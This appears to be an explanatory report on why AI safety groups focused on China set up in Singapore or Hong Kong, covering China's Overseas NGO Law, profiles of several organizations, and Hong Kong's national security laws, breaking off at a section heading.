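# Singapore and Hong Kong as bases for AI safety organizations that work on China

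## What an offshore base is and why mainland rules make one useful

Some groups that work on AI safety in China keep a company, an office or a regular programme in Singapore or Hong Kong. They work on frontier AI safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as misuse for weapons or loss of human control. Most of the people they want to work with live in mainland China, which here excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Singapore is a separate state. Hong Kong is part of the People's Republic of China but has its own company register, tax system and courts, and mainland law on associations and foreign groups does not apply there.

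An offshore base is any lasting presence that an AI safety organization working on China keeps outside the mainland. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, observes that China has been simplifying its rules for business, while its rules for nonprofits, especially foreign ones, remain hard to satisfy. An organization outside the mainland can hire, publish and host visitors without going through those nonprofit rules, but it has to deal with them when it wants to do something on the mainland.

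### A company, an office or a place to meet

People use "offshore base" for quite different things, and it helps to know which one a given group has.

A registered company is a legal person, so it can sign contracts, open a bank account, employ staff and receive grants in its own name. Nonprofits in both cities usually register as a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and whose members promise to contribute a small sum towards its debts if it closes. Registration is weak evidence of activity, because a company can have an address and a director without anyone working there. Registration also doesn't give a company the right to operate in the mainland.

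A staffed office gives a group people in the city who can do research and run projects day to day under local law. A legal entity has to sign the lease and pay the wages, but a host organization can do this. If a Singapore employee flies to Beijing to run an event for a Singapore nonprofit, however, mainland law governs the event.

An organization can hold meetings in a city without a company or an office there, as long as it has a venue, a host and people who can get there. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025) lists Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing group Concordia AI, as a contributor to the Singapore Conference on AI. On its own, a listing like that is evidence that someone took part in a meeting, but it doesn't show that they have an office in the city. A meeting also doesn't create an entity that could hold money or employ a researcher until the next one.

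The same conference page calls Concordia AI a social enterprise, which in the mainland means a company that trades for a social purpose and registers as a business. Independent groups there often take this form because a nonprofit, unlike a business, normally has to find a government body willing to supervise it before it can register. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024) estimates that perhaps one-third to two-thirds of grassroots groups, depending on location, cannot register as nonprofits.

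The supervisor rule seems unlikely to be relaxed soon. A 2018 draft regulation would have let science and technology organizations register without a supervisor, but the Ministry of Civil Affairs left the draft off its legislative agenda in June 2026, according to ICNL's country note on China.

### The Overseas NGO Law, step by step

The mainland's Overseas NGO Law, in force since 1 January 2017, governs what nonprofits from outside the mainland may do there. According to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was the law's principal drafter, and the legislature amended it once, in November 2017. The Beijing Public Security Bureau publishes an English translation of the original 2016 text, *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018).

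Article 2 defines overseas NGOs as foundations, social groups, think tanks and other nonprofit, nongovernmental social organizations "legally established overseas". A Singapore nonprofit clearly fits this definition, and so does one from Hong Kong, even though the city is part of China. The law's Chinese term for "overseas", *jingwai*, literally means "outside the borders" and legally includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, as ChinaFile's *Are NGOs in Taiwan, Hong Kong, and Macau Subject to This Law?* (2017) explains. According to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022), Hong Kong groups were starting about half of all the short-term activities that overseas NGOs filed with the police, which they would have had little reason to file if a Hong Kong address exempted them.

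The definition of an overseas NGO is less clear for companies that trade. ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs* discusses whether a foreign social enterprise counts as one and finds little in the law to settle the question. A group whose offshore entity is an ordinary company with shareholders might therefore argue that the law does not apply to it. But the police would have to agree, and the law gives local officials a good deal of discretion.

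Under Article 9, a group that the law covers can act lawfully in the mainland only by registering a representative office or filing for a "temporary activity". The police are the registration authority for both.

A **representative office** is the route for permanent work on the mainland. Under Article 10, the parent organization must have existed, and done substantive work outside the mainland, for more than two years, so a new Singapore nonprofit could not open a Beijing office for at least that long. It must also find an official sponsor, a government department or state-linked body from a published directory that agrees to oversee its work. Once the sponsor consents, the organization has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide.

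Applications tend to get stuck when a group seeks a sponsor. According to Morgan Lewis, the law is vague about what sponsors must do and how fast, and officials worry about liability for a foreign group's conduct, so many have little reason to agree. The firm counted 728 registered offices in March 2026, of which 62 had registered during 2025, the most in five years. That total overstates the prospects of a research group or think tank, because trade and industry associations made up nearly 80 percent of the offices registered in 2021, according to ChinaFile.

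Shanghai has recently made it easier for some overseas groups to find a sponsor. Since January 2025, its Pudong district has run a service that matches them with sponsors. Since January 2026, authorities in the Lin-gang area, a free-trade zone within Pudong, have been able to sponsor economic and technology organizations themselves. They also offer to refund half of certain costs, up to 2 million yuan for a global event. An AI safety group could argue that it is a technology organization, but it is hard to predict whether officials would agree or would see its work as policy advocacy.

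Even a successful applicant gets an office with fairly limited rights. The office is not a legal person, so the parent organization is legally responsible for what it does. Each year the office must get its sponsor to approve a plan of activities and a budget, then file them with the police, and it must also pass an inspection. It may not solicit donations in the mainland or, generally, recruit members. Police who suspect a violation may enter the premises, question staff, copy documents and look into bank accounts.

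A foreign group without a mainland office can run a temporary activity for up to one year if it works with a mainland partner, and it can file again if it needs longer. Under Article 16, the partner can be a state organ, a "people's organization" (an official mass body such as the Women's Federation), a public institution or a registered social organization. A Beijing police official told foreign groups in November 2018 that individuals and businesses do not qualify, according to a ChinaFile translation.

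A mainland group that registered as a company to avoid needing a sponsor is ineligible to partner with an overseas nonprofit. ICNL adds that groups registered as businesses cannot legally receive money from overseas NGOs, and that many foreign NGOs have confirmed they can no longer legally fund or work with them. An AI safety nonprofit in Singapore may therefore be unable to file a joint project with a Beijing organization that shares its aims but is registered as a company.

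An overseas group that has neither registered nor filed may not carry out any activity in the mainland, openly or covertly. Article 9 also bars it from entrusting or financing anyone else to act there on its behalf. Article 32 bars mainland organizations and individuals from accepting that money or acting as the group's agent. Under Article 46, police can shut the activity down, confiscate money and property, and in serious cases detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. Mainland people who knowingly cooperate face the same penalties. If police prohibit an overseas group's unfiled activity, the group may not open an office or run a temporary activity in the mainland for five years.

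As written, the law governs activities "in the mainland of China", so a seminar held in Singapore should fall outside it. But according to ICNL, there were reports in the years after 2016 of police applying the law to foreign organizations that funded or worked with Chinese nonprofits on activities abroad. ICNL could not establish how widespread this was.

**Exchanges between universities and research institutes.** Article 53 places overseas schools, hospitals, academic organizations, and research institutes in natural science and engineering under separate state regulations when they work with mainland bodies of those kinds. ChinaFile reads it as requiring the same type of institution on both sides, so the law would apply to a foreign university working with a Chinese NGO but not to one working with a Chinese university.

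On paper, Article 53 of the Overseas NGO Law is the most promising opening for AI safety work, since much of that work is academic research. The law professor Mark Sidel argued in *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China* (2021) that little of this opening was left. In 2018 and 2019, the police ministry began to draw universities into the law's procedures through joint meetings and training. Universities then wrote rules requiring even small projects to get approval from academic leaders and party committees, and to pass reviews by the university's own security office and by outside police and education agencies. Sidel was writing during pandemic border controls. Travel has since become easier, but he expected the political restrictions to outlast the pandemic. It is safer to assume that projects under Article 53 still need approval, but from different offices.

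### An example: a two-day workshop in Beijing

Suppose a Singapore nonprofit, a company limited by guarantee with four staff, wants to hold a workshop on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It hopes to gather thirty researchers at a hotel near the university district in Beijing on 20 and 21 May.

The nonprofit first has to work out whether the event counts as a temporary activity. The law doesn't define the term, and ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* noted in the law's first year that nobody could say whether short meetings needed filing. Officials later said they look at three things: whether the overseas group provides funding, whether it will publicize the event or its results, and whether foreign participants act in its name. This workshop meets all three. The answer might well be different if a Beijing university had organized and paid for the event and one of the nonprofit's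 researchers had come to speak in a personal capacity. Removing only the funding would not settle the matter, because an event can still qualify on the other two grounds.

Instead of filing, the nonprofit could try to use Article 53 by calling itself an academic organization or an engineering research institute. The law defines neither term, so a cautious organizer would still file. A laboratory that publishes technical papers would have a better claim than a policy group, since Article 2 lists think tanks among the bodies the law covers. The claim would be stronger still with a Singapore university as the foreign host, but the Beijing side would then face the university approvals that Sidel described.

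The organization therefore needs a mainland partner. The people it knows best in Beijing may work at a social enterprise, which the police will not accept as a partner. Tsinghua University is a more plausible choice. As a public university, it counts as a public institution, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) places it at the centre of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of mainland bodies concerned with frontier risks. Other members of that network might also qualify if their legal form is on the Article 16 list.

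From then on the partner deals with the authorities, while the nonprofit supplies proof of its legal existence, a signed agreement and evidence of where the money comes from. The partner obtains approval from its own supervising authority and files with the Beijing police at least 15 days ahead, so by 5 May for a workshop opening on 20 May. The police official said in 2018 that missing this deadline had caused many refusals. One foreign group told ChinaFile that preparing its documents took several weeks and cost over US$1,000, so starting in February would be sensible. ChinaFile knew of no filing that the police had openly rejected over its content. Filings were more likely to stall earlier, when no partner could be found or the partner's supervisor would not sign.

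Article 22 requires the nonprofit to run its mainland spending through the partner's bank account and to keep separate books for it. The nonprofit would breach this rule if it paid the Beijing hotel directly from Singapore or asked a friendly local company to pay the bill. Staff who need work permits for the visit apply with the receipt from the filing. A written report on the workshop and its spending is due within 30 days of the workshop's end, by 20 June.

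If no partner comes forward, the nonprofit can hold the workshop in Singapore and invite the same thirty people. Under the ordinary reading of the law, it would not have to file anything. The researchers from Beijing may still need their employers' permission to travel.

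## AI safety groups with a base in Singapore or Hong Kong and the reasons they give

Only a handful of AI safety groups with an interest in China have set up, or tried to set up, in Singapore or Hong Kong. Concordia AI is a Beijing company with a second office in Singapore. AI Governance Exchange began as two newsletter writers who wanted to register a nonprofit there. AI Safety Hong Kong consists of volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere.

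The groups explained their choice of city in interviews, press releases and fundraising appeals, where people don't dwell on awkward reasons. Anyone with colleagues in Beijing has extra cause to be careful. The stated reasons are still the best evidence available, but unstated ones may also have mattered.

### A Beijing group with a second office in Singapore

Brian Tse got into AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at a hardware start-up. He said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the October 2025 episode *Chinese AI*, that he then went to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia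 AI at about that time.

Concordia takes part in the committees that write China's national AI standards, and it advises government bodies. It also helps AI companies and laboratories write safety frameworks. Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab together wrote what Tse calls the first comprehensive Chinese framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia also publishes English-language reports on AI safety in China for foreign readers. After the first report, in 2023, it briefed more than a dozen organizations, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

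The podcast's host suggested that Concordia might be the Chinese counterpart of FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that does technical research and runs international meetings. Tse agreed that the two had a lot in common, but pointed to Concordia's role in national policy and standards. That work would be hard to do from abroad. Concordia has shown no sign of leaving Beijing, and its Singapore office looks like an addition rather than a replacement. In late 2025, its job listing *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity* required the researcher to spend at least 70 percent of the year in the Beijing office.

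Concordia's links with Singapore go back at least to December 2023, when the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) listed Tse as a contributor. Some time after mid-2024, the group advertised for a researcher to support its "growing presence" in the city. The job, advertised as *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, included work with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing. Applicants had to understand professional Mandarin and be willing to spend at least half the year in Singapore, and Concordia preferred citizens or permanent residents. In July 2025, Concordia published a report on AI safety in Singapore.

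By then Concordia AI had at least one person in Singapore. *AI Governance in Singapore*, its invitation to an event about the report, lists Jonathan Lee as a project manager based there. Lee had worked on foreign affairs and defence for the Singapore government. The invitation also says Concordia has "offices in Beijing and Singapore".

None of these documents contains the Singapore office's legal name, opening date or headcount. Indexed pages from Singapore's company register include no company under Concordia's name, but the index is incomplete. Concordia might also be using another name, or it might have no Singapore entity and another organization might employ its staff there. The index does include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local organization that has run events with Concordia and became a company limited by guarantee on 29 December 2025 (companieshouse.sg, *SINGAPORE AI SAFETY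 HUB LTD*).

Nobody outside Concordia can tell what kind of legal entity, if any, it has in Singapore. This matters because China's Overseas NGO Law clearly covers a Singapore nonprofit's work in Beijing but may not cover an ordinary company's.

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia was excited to have an office in Singapore because the country was well placed to be "the meeting between the East and the West". He cited its strength in AI research, its neutrality between the United States and China, and its record of bringing experts together. The 2025 Singapore Conference on AI gathered more than 100 experts, who agreed on a list of research priorities that included the risk of losing control of AI systems. He also said that many leading American and Chinese companies have offices in the city, and that it has an active AI testing industry and a government AI safety institute.

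The host had asked him about Singapore as a venue for unofficial talks between experts, though, not about why Concordia had opened an office there. Most of his answer explains why someone would hold a meeting in Singapore, which a group can do without having an office there. The presence of companies is a better argument for a permanent office, since Concordia's work with AI developers depends on regular contact, and in Singapore its staff can meet people from both countries without anyone crossing the Pacific.

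Fortune (2026) supports Tse's account, at least on the companies. It reported in June 2026 that AI firms from both countries were setting up in Singapore, and judged that geopolitics drew them as much as economics did. Singapore's government encourages this view of the country. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told a policy conference in July 2025 that some people found Singapore boring, but that others would die to have its stability and the trust people place in it.

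Concordia may have other reasons that Tse did not mention. A Singapore entity could accept overseas nonprofit money, which mainland rules bar Concordia's Beijing company from taking, and use it for work outside the mainland. An office abroad also makes it easier to hire foreigners who don't want to move to Beijing. Both motives are plausible, but they are inferences from the rules, and Tse and his colleagues have published nothing that confirms them.

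### A Singapore company for the sake of neutrality

The founders of AI Governance Exchange made a much more openly political case. Yuanyuan (Sarah) Sun is a former machine-learning engineer with two physics degrees from Oxford. Jeffery Wang had been a policy researcher in Beijing at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Together they wrote the newsletter China AI Frontier. In the spring of 2025 they asked for donations on Manifund, a website where individuals fund small projects, so they could register a company limited by guarantee in Singapore.

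The founders planned to advise Western organizations that were already talking to China but did not, they thought, understand how its government works. They also wanted to give Chinese AI laboratories teaching material on foreign safety rules, such as the European Union's code of practice, and to help others demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities in ways that would convince Chinese policymakers. They said they had already advised several governance organizations but preferred not to name them publicly.

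Sun wrote in *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding* that a base in Singapore would give the group "independence from both US and Chinese government controls" and let it arrange conversations that neither side could arrange directly. The founders also had a deadline, because a large machine-learning conference would be held in Singapore that April. Many of the Chinese and American researchers who would attend could not easily visit each other's countries.

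Sun expected donors to ask why they should not simply support Concordia. She answered that a Singapore group could take on projects that Chinese organizations had to avoid because of "sensitivity concerns". She did not name the projects, but they might include two from the plan, helping to demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials and briefing AI governance organizations that want to set up crisis hotlines with China. Her answer is the closest that anyone in the field has come to giving political limits on the mainland as a reason to be based elsewhere.

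A Singapore address would have removed only some of those limits. It would have put the company itself beyond the direct reach of mainland regulators, but the laboratories and policymakers it hoped to influence are on the mainland. A project that is too sensitive for a Chinese organization to run may also be too sensitive for a Chinese researcher to join. Sun and Wang would still have come under the Overseas NGO Law if they had taught a laboratory's staff in Beijing. A Singapore base would have helped most with work that needs no mainland participants, such as briefing Western organizations.

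Sun also explained why the group would not use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages grants for a project with no legal entity of its own. She wrote that this would mean registering as a US-based entity, and that the founders wanted to be in Singapore for neutrality. A project with a fiscal sponsor doesn't register anywhere, but her worry still makes sense. The sponsor holds the project's contracts and bank account, so if the sponsor were American, a wary Chinese university would be dealing with an American charity.

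The company was probably never set up. The founders have posted no update about registration on their appeal, and the name AI Governance Exchange doesn't appear in the indexed pages of the company register. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, because donors gave more than Sun had said the legal set-up would cost. The group may have registered under a different name, or the founders may have moved on to other things.

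Even if they did register, the company might have had very little presence in Singapore. The founders worked remotely and lived on their savings. They budgeted for a nominee director, a virtual office address and, if donors were generous, one month of working in the city in person. Legally, the company would have been an independent Singapore nonprofit that could sign contracts and receive grants, but two people working remotely would not have built many local relationships.

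### American groups with and without an office

FAR.AI, founded in 2022, announced its first office outside the United States, in Singapore, on 30 July 2026. The press release, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), does not mention China. FAR.AI is a useful comparison because it has no stated China programme but chose the same city for reasons that sound much like Tse's.

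Edward Yee, FAR.AI's chief growth officer, credited Singapore with technical ambition, strong institutions and a serious commitment to responsible AI. The release also mentions Singapore's ability to bring together government, academia and industry, and its growing role in international discussions of AI governance. FAR.AI's account is more specific than Concordia's about local partners. FAR.AI is working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator that leads Singapore's work on AI governance, to test how persuasive chatbots can be and how that might affect vulnerable users. It has also worked with the Cyber Security Agency on a discussion paper about AI agents, and it does research with Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore.

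When a group that works on China praises Singapore's institutions and its strength as a place to hold meetings, that is weak evidence that the group chose Singapore because of its China work. Those qualities also attract organizations that would have come without any interest in China. Tse's points about neutrality and the presence of Chinese firms are more informative, since FAR.AI mentioned neither in its announcement. FAR.AI did not disclose the office's planned headcount or legal form.

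FAR.AI has been involved in China work before, through the Safe AI Forum. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the forum after helping to develop the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide had studied Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI and worked for several research groups that specialize in China, according to SCAI's *Fynn HEIDE* (2025). The forum researches coordination between the American and Chinese governments and joint projects with foreign experts. *Safe AI Forum*, a page by the research training programme MATS, describes the forum's focus as China and the West.

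Safe AI Forum is legally based in the United States, and there is no sign that it has a company or an office in Singapore or Hong Kong. It started in 2023 as a project fiscally sponsored by FAR.AI, which announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the separation was complete. The forum now describes itself as a US 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists it under its formal name.

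That history counts against Sun's argument about neutrality. The forum took the route she rejected, and its American legal home did not keep Chinese scientists away. It held one of its dialogues in Beijing in 2024, before it had fully separated from its American sponsor. Still, a gathering of famous scientists is probably the easiest sort of event to get permission for, and two unknown founders with an American sponsor might have been less welcome.

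The Safe AI Forum works in Singapore through other groups. Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* records that the forum joined Concordia and the Singapore AI Safety Hub in organizing a workshop there on research priorities, with IMDA's support. The field is small, and people move between these groups. According to MATS, Yawen Duan led the work on Concordia's risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab and then became a senior researcher at the forum. An organization with partners like these in the city may not need its own office there.

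AI Safety Asia's legal base is harder to determine. The group calls itself a "global non-profit" established in 2024 and a neutral convener, but its funding appeal does not give a country of registration. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists it under Manila, though a directory entry is only weak evidence of where the group is legally based.

Its founder, Edward Tsoi Mang Hin, sits on an advisory board at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, founded a Hong Kong charity that supports education in Myanmar, and used to be on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*. Tsoi has given no public reason for his new organization's location. It describes itself as global and not as a Hong Kong group, but his past role at Amnesty is not enough evidence to say why.

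AI Safety Asia describes its work as starting in Southeast Asia, and China is not its main focus. The acknowledgments in its 2025 report on Southeast Asia, published by Brookings (2025), include officials from Brunei and the Philippines. The group says it has worked with more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries. A base close to the mainland is therefore much less important for AI Safety Asia than for Concordia.

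### The case for Hong Kong

AI Safety Hong Kong has made the fullest argument for Hong Kong as a base. It started monthly webinars in April 2026 and calls itself the city's first organization dedicated to AI safety "fieldbuilding", getting more people to learn about a subject and work on it. Kenneth Chan, who runs Effective Altruism Hong Kong, put the team together and manages its daily work. Abeer Sharma, a lawyer with a doctorate from the University of Hong Kong, leads on research and policy. Aya Lowe, a technology policy adviser, handles communications, and Chris Barnes works on risk technology in the city's banking sector.

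The group's members are all volunteers. When they applied for a grant in 2026, the group had no legal entity and members had been paying its costs themselves. They planned to incorporate if they received the grant. About 20 to 25 people were attending the monthly reading groups, with more than 40 signing up, and webinars usually drew a live audience of at least 50 from around the world. The volunteers were also helping to start a student group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

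In its application, AI Safety Hong Kong says that the worldwide AI safety movement has very few links with Chinese researchers and laboratories. Groups such as Concordia and the Safe AI Forum connect the two sides, but hardly anyone is building up the field from within the Chinese industry. The applicants concede that Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou have more laboratories and technical talent, but they think fieldbuilding in Hong Kong would have the most influence on the industry as a whole.

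One of their reasons is that Hong Kong has its own legal and regulatory system, separate from the mainland's, so a group can register there without first finding a government supervisor. People from Shenzhen can come to a reading group in Hong Kong, but the volunteers would have to take the Overseas NGO Law into account if they held one in Shenzhen.

As a further reason, they write that Hong Kong is becoming the financial centre of the Chinese AI industry, where laboratories incorporate, raise capital and launch products for the world, and that the city's government wants it to be a "superconnector" between the mainland and global markets. But they don't explain how being near the investors would change what a laboratory in Hangzhou does. One route might be for banks and fund managers to ask companies about severe risks before investing. The group plans to publish research on AI in the city's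 financial sector, which might be a first step.

The group's last reason is that a growing number of people cross the border from Shenzhen for its events. The application doesn't say how many, but the number can't be large because the events draw around two dozen people in total. The applicants list the risk that they will remain "a small English-speaking bubble" that never reaches the mainland industry, and say they are talking with other groups that translate teaching material into Chinese.

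Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia had counted around 31 groups in China with published papers on AI safety, and that Hong Kong was among the top five cities, after Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. The volunteers therefore have researchers nearby to recruit and invite, although they complain that most public discussion of AI risk in the city is about bias and privacy.

The University of Hong Kong is taking a similar approach with more resources. Its Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub, which is still under development, aims to do research, train officials and industry leaders from poorer countries, and encourage dialogue between China and the United States. It wants to make the city a centre for AI governance by using its "unique geopolitical and institutional standing", which presumably means that Hong Kong is part of China but has its own institutions. The Hub has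 hosted one closed-door meeting, where officials and experts discussed three topics, including Hong Kong's prospects as a governance hub.

The Hub belongs to a university, so it can work through an existing legal entity and doesn't have to solve the problems that occupied Sun and Wang. Article 53 of the Overseas NGO Law may also make exchanges on the mainland easier for a university. However, the Hub's interests are much wider than frontier AI safety and include ethics, culture and the needs of developing countries.

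Neither Hong Kong group really chose the city over Singapore. The University of Hong Kong could hardly have put its centre anywhere else, and the volunteers already had jobs and networks in the city. Their arguments explain why they think work in Hong Kong is worth doing, but are poor evidence that an organization free to choose its location would go there.

### The stated reasons side by side

| Group | Legal home and local presence | Stated reason for the city |
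|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing social enterprise; office in Singapore, legal form unknown | Singapore's record as a convener, its neutrality, American and Chinese firms, AI research and testing (The Cognitive Revolution) |
| AI Governance Exchange | Planned a Singapore company limited by guarantee; no sign of registration | Independence from both governments; projects too sensitive for Chinese groups (Sun) |
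| FAR.AI | US nonprofit; Singapore office since July 2026 | Strong institutions, existing partners, a base for work across Asia-Pacific (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*) |
| AI Safety Hong Kong | Volunteers in Hong Kong; no legal entity when they applied for funding | Separate legal system, financing of Chinese AI firms, visitors from Shenzhen (AI Safety Hong Kong) |
| Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub | Part of the University of Hong Kong | The city's geopolitical and institutional standing (Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub) |
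| Safe AI Forum | US charity; joint events in Singapore, no known office | None found |
| AI Safety Asia | Country of registration unknown; a directory lists Manila | None found |

### Did the national security law send groups to Singapore?

None of these groups has publicly given the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020 as a reason for choosing Singapore. The law may explain the pattern, but that is an inference. Hong Kong would once have been the obvious place for a group that wanted to be near the mainland but outside its rules on associations, yet the two best-known China-focused plans for an offshore base were both for Singapore.

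There is no evidence that any of these groups had been in Hong Kong or had considered going there, so nothing suggests the law drove them out. Concordia expanded from Beijing, FAR.AI came from the United States, and the founders of AI Governance Exchange were working remotely. All three made their Singapore plans after 2020, but this is weak evidence that the law influenced them, because so few AI safety groups worked on China before then that there is no earlier pattern to compare with.

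Sun's appeal comes closest to supporting the claim. A group that wants independence from Chinese government controls would have trouble getting it in Hong Kong, which belongs to China, and the 2020 law made that harder to overlook. But Sun didn't mention Hong Kong. She drew a contrast with organizations on the mainland, and she also wanted independence from Washington, which would have given her reason to choose a third country even without the law.

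AI Safety Hong Kong, which operates in the city, is the only group here that mentions national security law. It tells donors that its work consists of public education, research and meetings, that its events and materials are open, and that it speaks to the government through official consultations and does not lobby. It adds that none of its activities breaks any applicable national security law. This is the volunteers' own judgement, which no court or official has endorsed. Its inclusion suggests that they expected donors to worry about the law.

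The others' silence about Hong Kong's security law proves little. Tse has staff in Beijing and works with Chinese government bodies, so he would be unlikely to criticize the law on an American podcast whatever he thought of it. The law may also have led people to rule out Hong Kong before they compared the two cities. The founders could settle this by saying which places they considered and rejected, and why, but none has done so publicly. For now, the better-supported explanation is that Singapore attracted these groups with things Hong Kong could not have offered under any security law, above all a government that is neither Chinese nor American.

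## What Hong Kong's national security laws say about groups with foreign ties

Two laws set the limits for Hong Kong groups with foreign donors, staff or contacts: Beijing's 2020 national security law and the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, which Hong Kong's legislature passed in March 2024. Neither law bans foreign funding as such, but foreign funding and foreign contacts are elements of serious crimes under both, and policy groups usually have a lot of both.

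### How Beijing made the 2020 law

Hong Kong normally makes its own laws. Under Article 18 of the Basic Law, its constitutional document, a national law applies there only if Beijing lists it in Annex III. According to Brand Hong Kong's *Law on Safeguarding National Security in Hong Kong* (2023), a government summary, the National People's Congress decided on 28 May 2020 that its Standing Committee should write a security law for the city. The committee passed the law on 30 June, and the Hong Kong government brought it into force the same day.

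Before the 2020 national security law took effect, the Standing Committee in Beijing consulted the Hong Kong government and a committee on the Basic Law, according to the preamble in vLex's *Implementation Rules For Article 43* (2026). Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, objected that nobody consulted the public and that residents first saw the text at 11 p.m. on 30 June, when it took effect. Hong Kong's legislature never voted on the law, which overrides any local law that conflicts with it and which the Standing Committee can interpret. In the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Safeguarding National Security (Procedural Matters) Regulation* (2026), officials defend the law as ending a long period in which Hong Kong was "defenceless" on national security.

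The official English translation is the Hong Kong Government's *The Law of the People’s Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020). It contains four kinds of offence:

- **Secession** is trying to separate Hong Kong or any other part of China from the country, or to change its legal status unlawfully, with or without force.
- **Subversion** is using force or other unlawful means to overthrow the political system or seriously disrupt the work of government.
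- **Terrorist activities** are violence, sabotage and similar acts that people use to coerce a government or frighten the public for political ends.
- **Collusion** is working with a foreign country or "external elements" to endanger national security.

An AI safety group is unlikely to do anything resembling the first three offences, but some elements of collusion describe things that such a group does every month.

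### Foreign funding and instructions under Article 29

A person commits collusion under Article 29 of the 2020 national security law by stealing, spying out, buying or unlawfully providing "State secrets or intelligence concerning national security" for someone outside the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau. The recipient can be a government, a university in California or a private individual in Singapore. The law defines neither state secrets nor intelligence.

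Article 29 also covers five hostile acts when a person has outside help with them. The help can be "instructions, control, funding or other kinds of support", and it can come directly or through someone else. Conspiring with an outsider, or asking one to carry out the act, also counts. The acts are:

1. waging war on China, or using or threatening force to seriously undermine its sovereignty
2. seriously disrupting the making or carrying out of laws or policies by the Hong Kong or central government
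3. rigging or undermining a Hong Kong election
4. imposing sanctions or a blockade, or "engaging in other hostile activities", against Hong Kong or China
5. using unlawful means to provoke hatred of either government among Hong Kong residents

Foreign funding on its own is therefore not a crime under Article 29. A group that takes an American grant to study how companies test their models has the foreign link but has committed none of the five acts. For policy disruption, elections and hatred, prosecutors must also show that serious consequences were likely, but they don't have to show this for sanctions. As written, the article makes it an offence to ask a foreign government to impose sanctions on China, even if that government ignores the request.

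The usual sentence is three to ten years in prison, and up to life in grave cases. An organization that commits an offence under the law pays a fine, and the authorities must then suspend its operation or revoke its licence. They can deport staff who are not permanent residents, in some cases without prosecuting them.

### Conduct outside Hong Kong

Article 38 extends the law to people who are not permanent residents of Hong Kong and who commit an offence "against" the city from somewhere else. Commentators often read it as a claim to jurisdiction over everyone on Earth, which is roughly right, except that the offence must be against Hong Kong, whereas Article 29 also protects the rest of China. Article 38 clearly covers a researcher in London who urges Parliament to sanction Hong Kong officials, but it is less clear that it covers one who urges restrictions on a company in Hangzhou.

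Article 37 has no such limit. It applies to Hong Kong permanent residents, and to any organization set up in the city, wherever they act. The law therefore still covers a Hong Kong nonprofit when it holds a sensitive meeting in Singapore. It also covers a permanent resident who moves there and joins a Singapore nonprofit, although the authorities would have trouble enforcing it until that person returned.

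### Bail, judges and mainland jurisdiction

Hong Kong courts ordinarily presume in favour of bail, but in national security cases Article 42 requires the judge to refuse it unless there are sufficient grounds for believing that the suspect will not continue to endanger national security. A defendant can therefore spend a long time in custody before any court decides what a disputed phrase in the law means.

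Only judges designated by the chief executive, who heads the city's government, can hear national security cases. Each designation lasts a year, and a judge loses it by making any statement that endangers national security. For trials in the Court of First Instance, the secretary for justice can replace the jury with three judges. One permitted ground is the "involvement of foreign factors", which a prosecution over a foreign grant would almost by definition include.

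The law keeps some ordinary protections. Defendants are presumed innocent and can choose a lawyer, trials are normally open, and no prosecution can start without the written consent of the secretary for justice.

Beijing also has an Office for Safeguarding National Security in the city, and Hong Kong's authorities have no jurisdiction over what its staff do in the course of duty. Under Article 55, the office can take over a case with the central government's approval if foreign involvement makes the case too complex for Hong Kong, if the city's government cannot enforce the law, or if there is a major and imminent threat. Mainland prosecutors and a mainland court then handle the case under mainland procedure. Since May 2025, Hong Kong's public servants have had to give the office all necessary help when it takes over a case, according to The Standard's *Enhanced local national security legislation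 now in force*.

In June 2026 the government widened the range of cases that can come under the national security rules on bail and designated judges. Under the new regulation, the chief executive can certify that an act in any criminal case involves national security. Those rules then apply to the case, and no court can question the certificate. *New Hong Kong law allows national security procedures to extend* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the regulation covers older cases too. If police were investigating a nonprofit for false accounting, a certificate could turn the investigation into a national security case. The Department of Justice correctly stresses that the regulation creates no new crime, penalty or enforcement power, but a certificate can still make bail harder to get.

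### Information demands on agents of "external forces"

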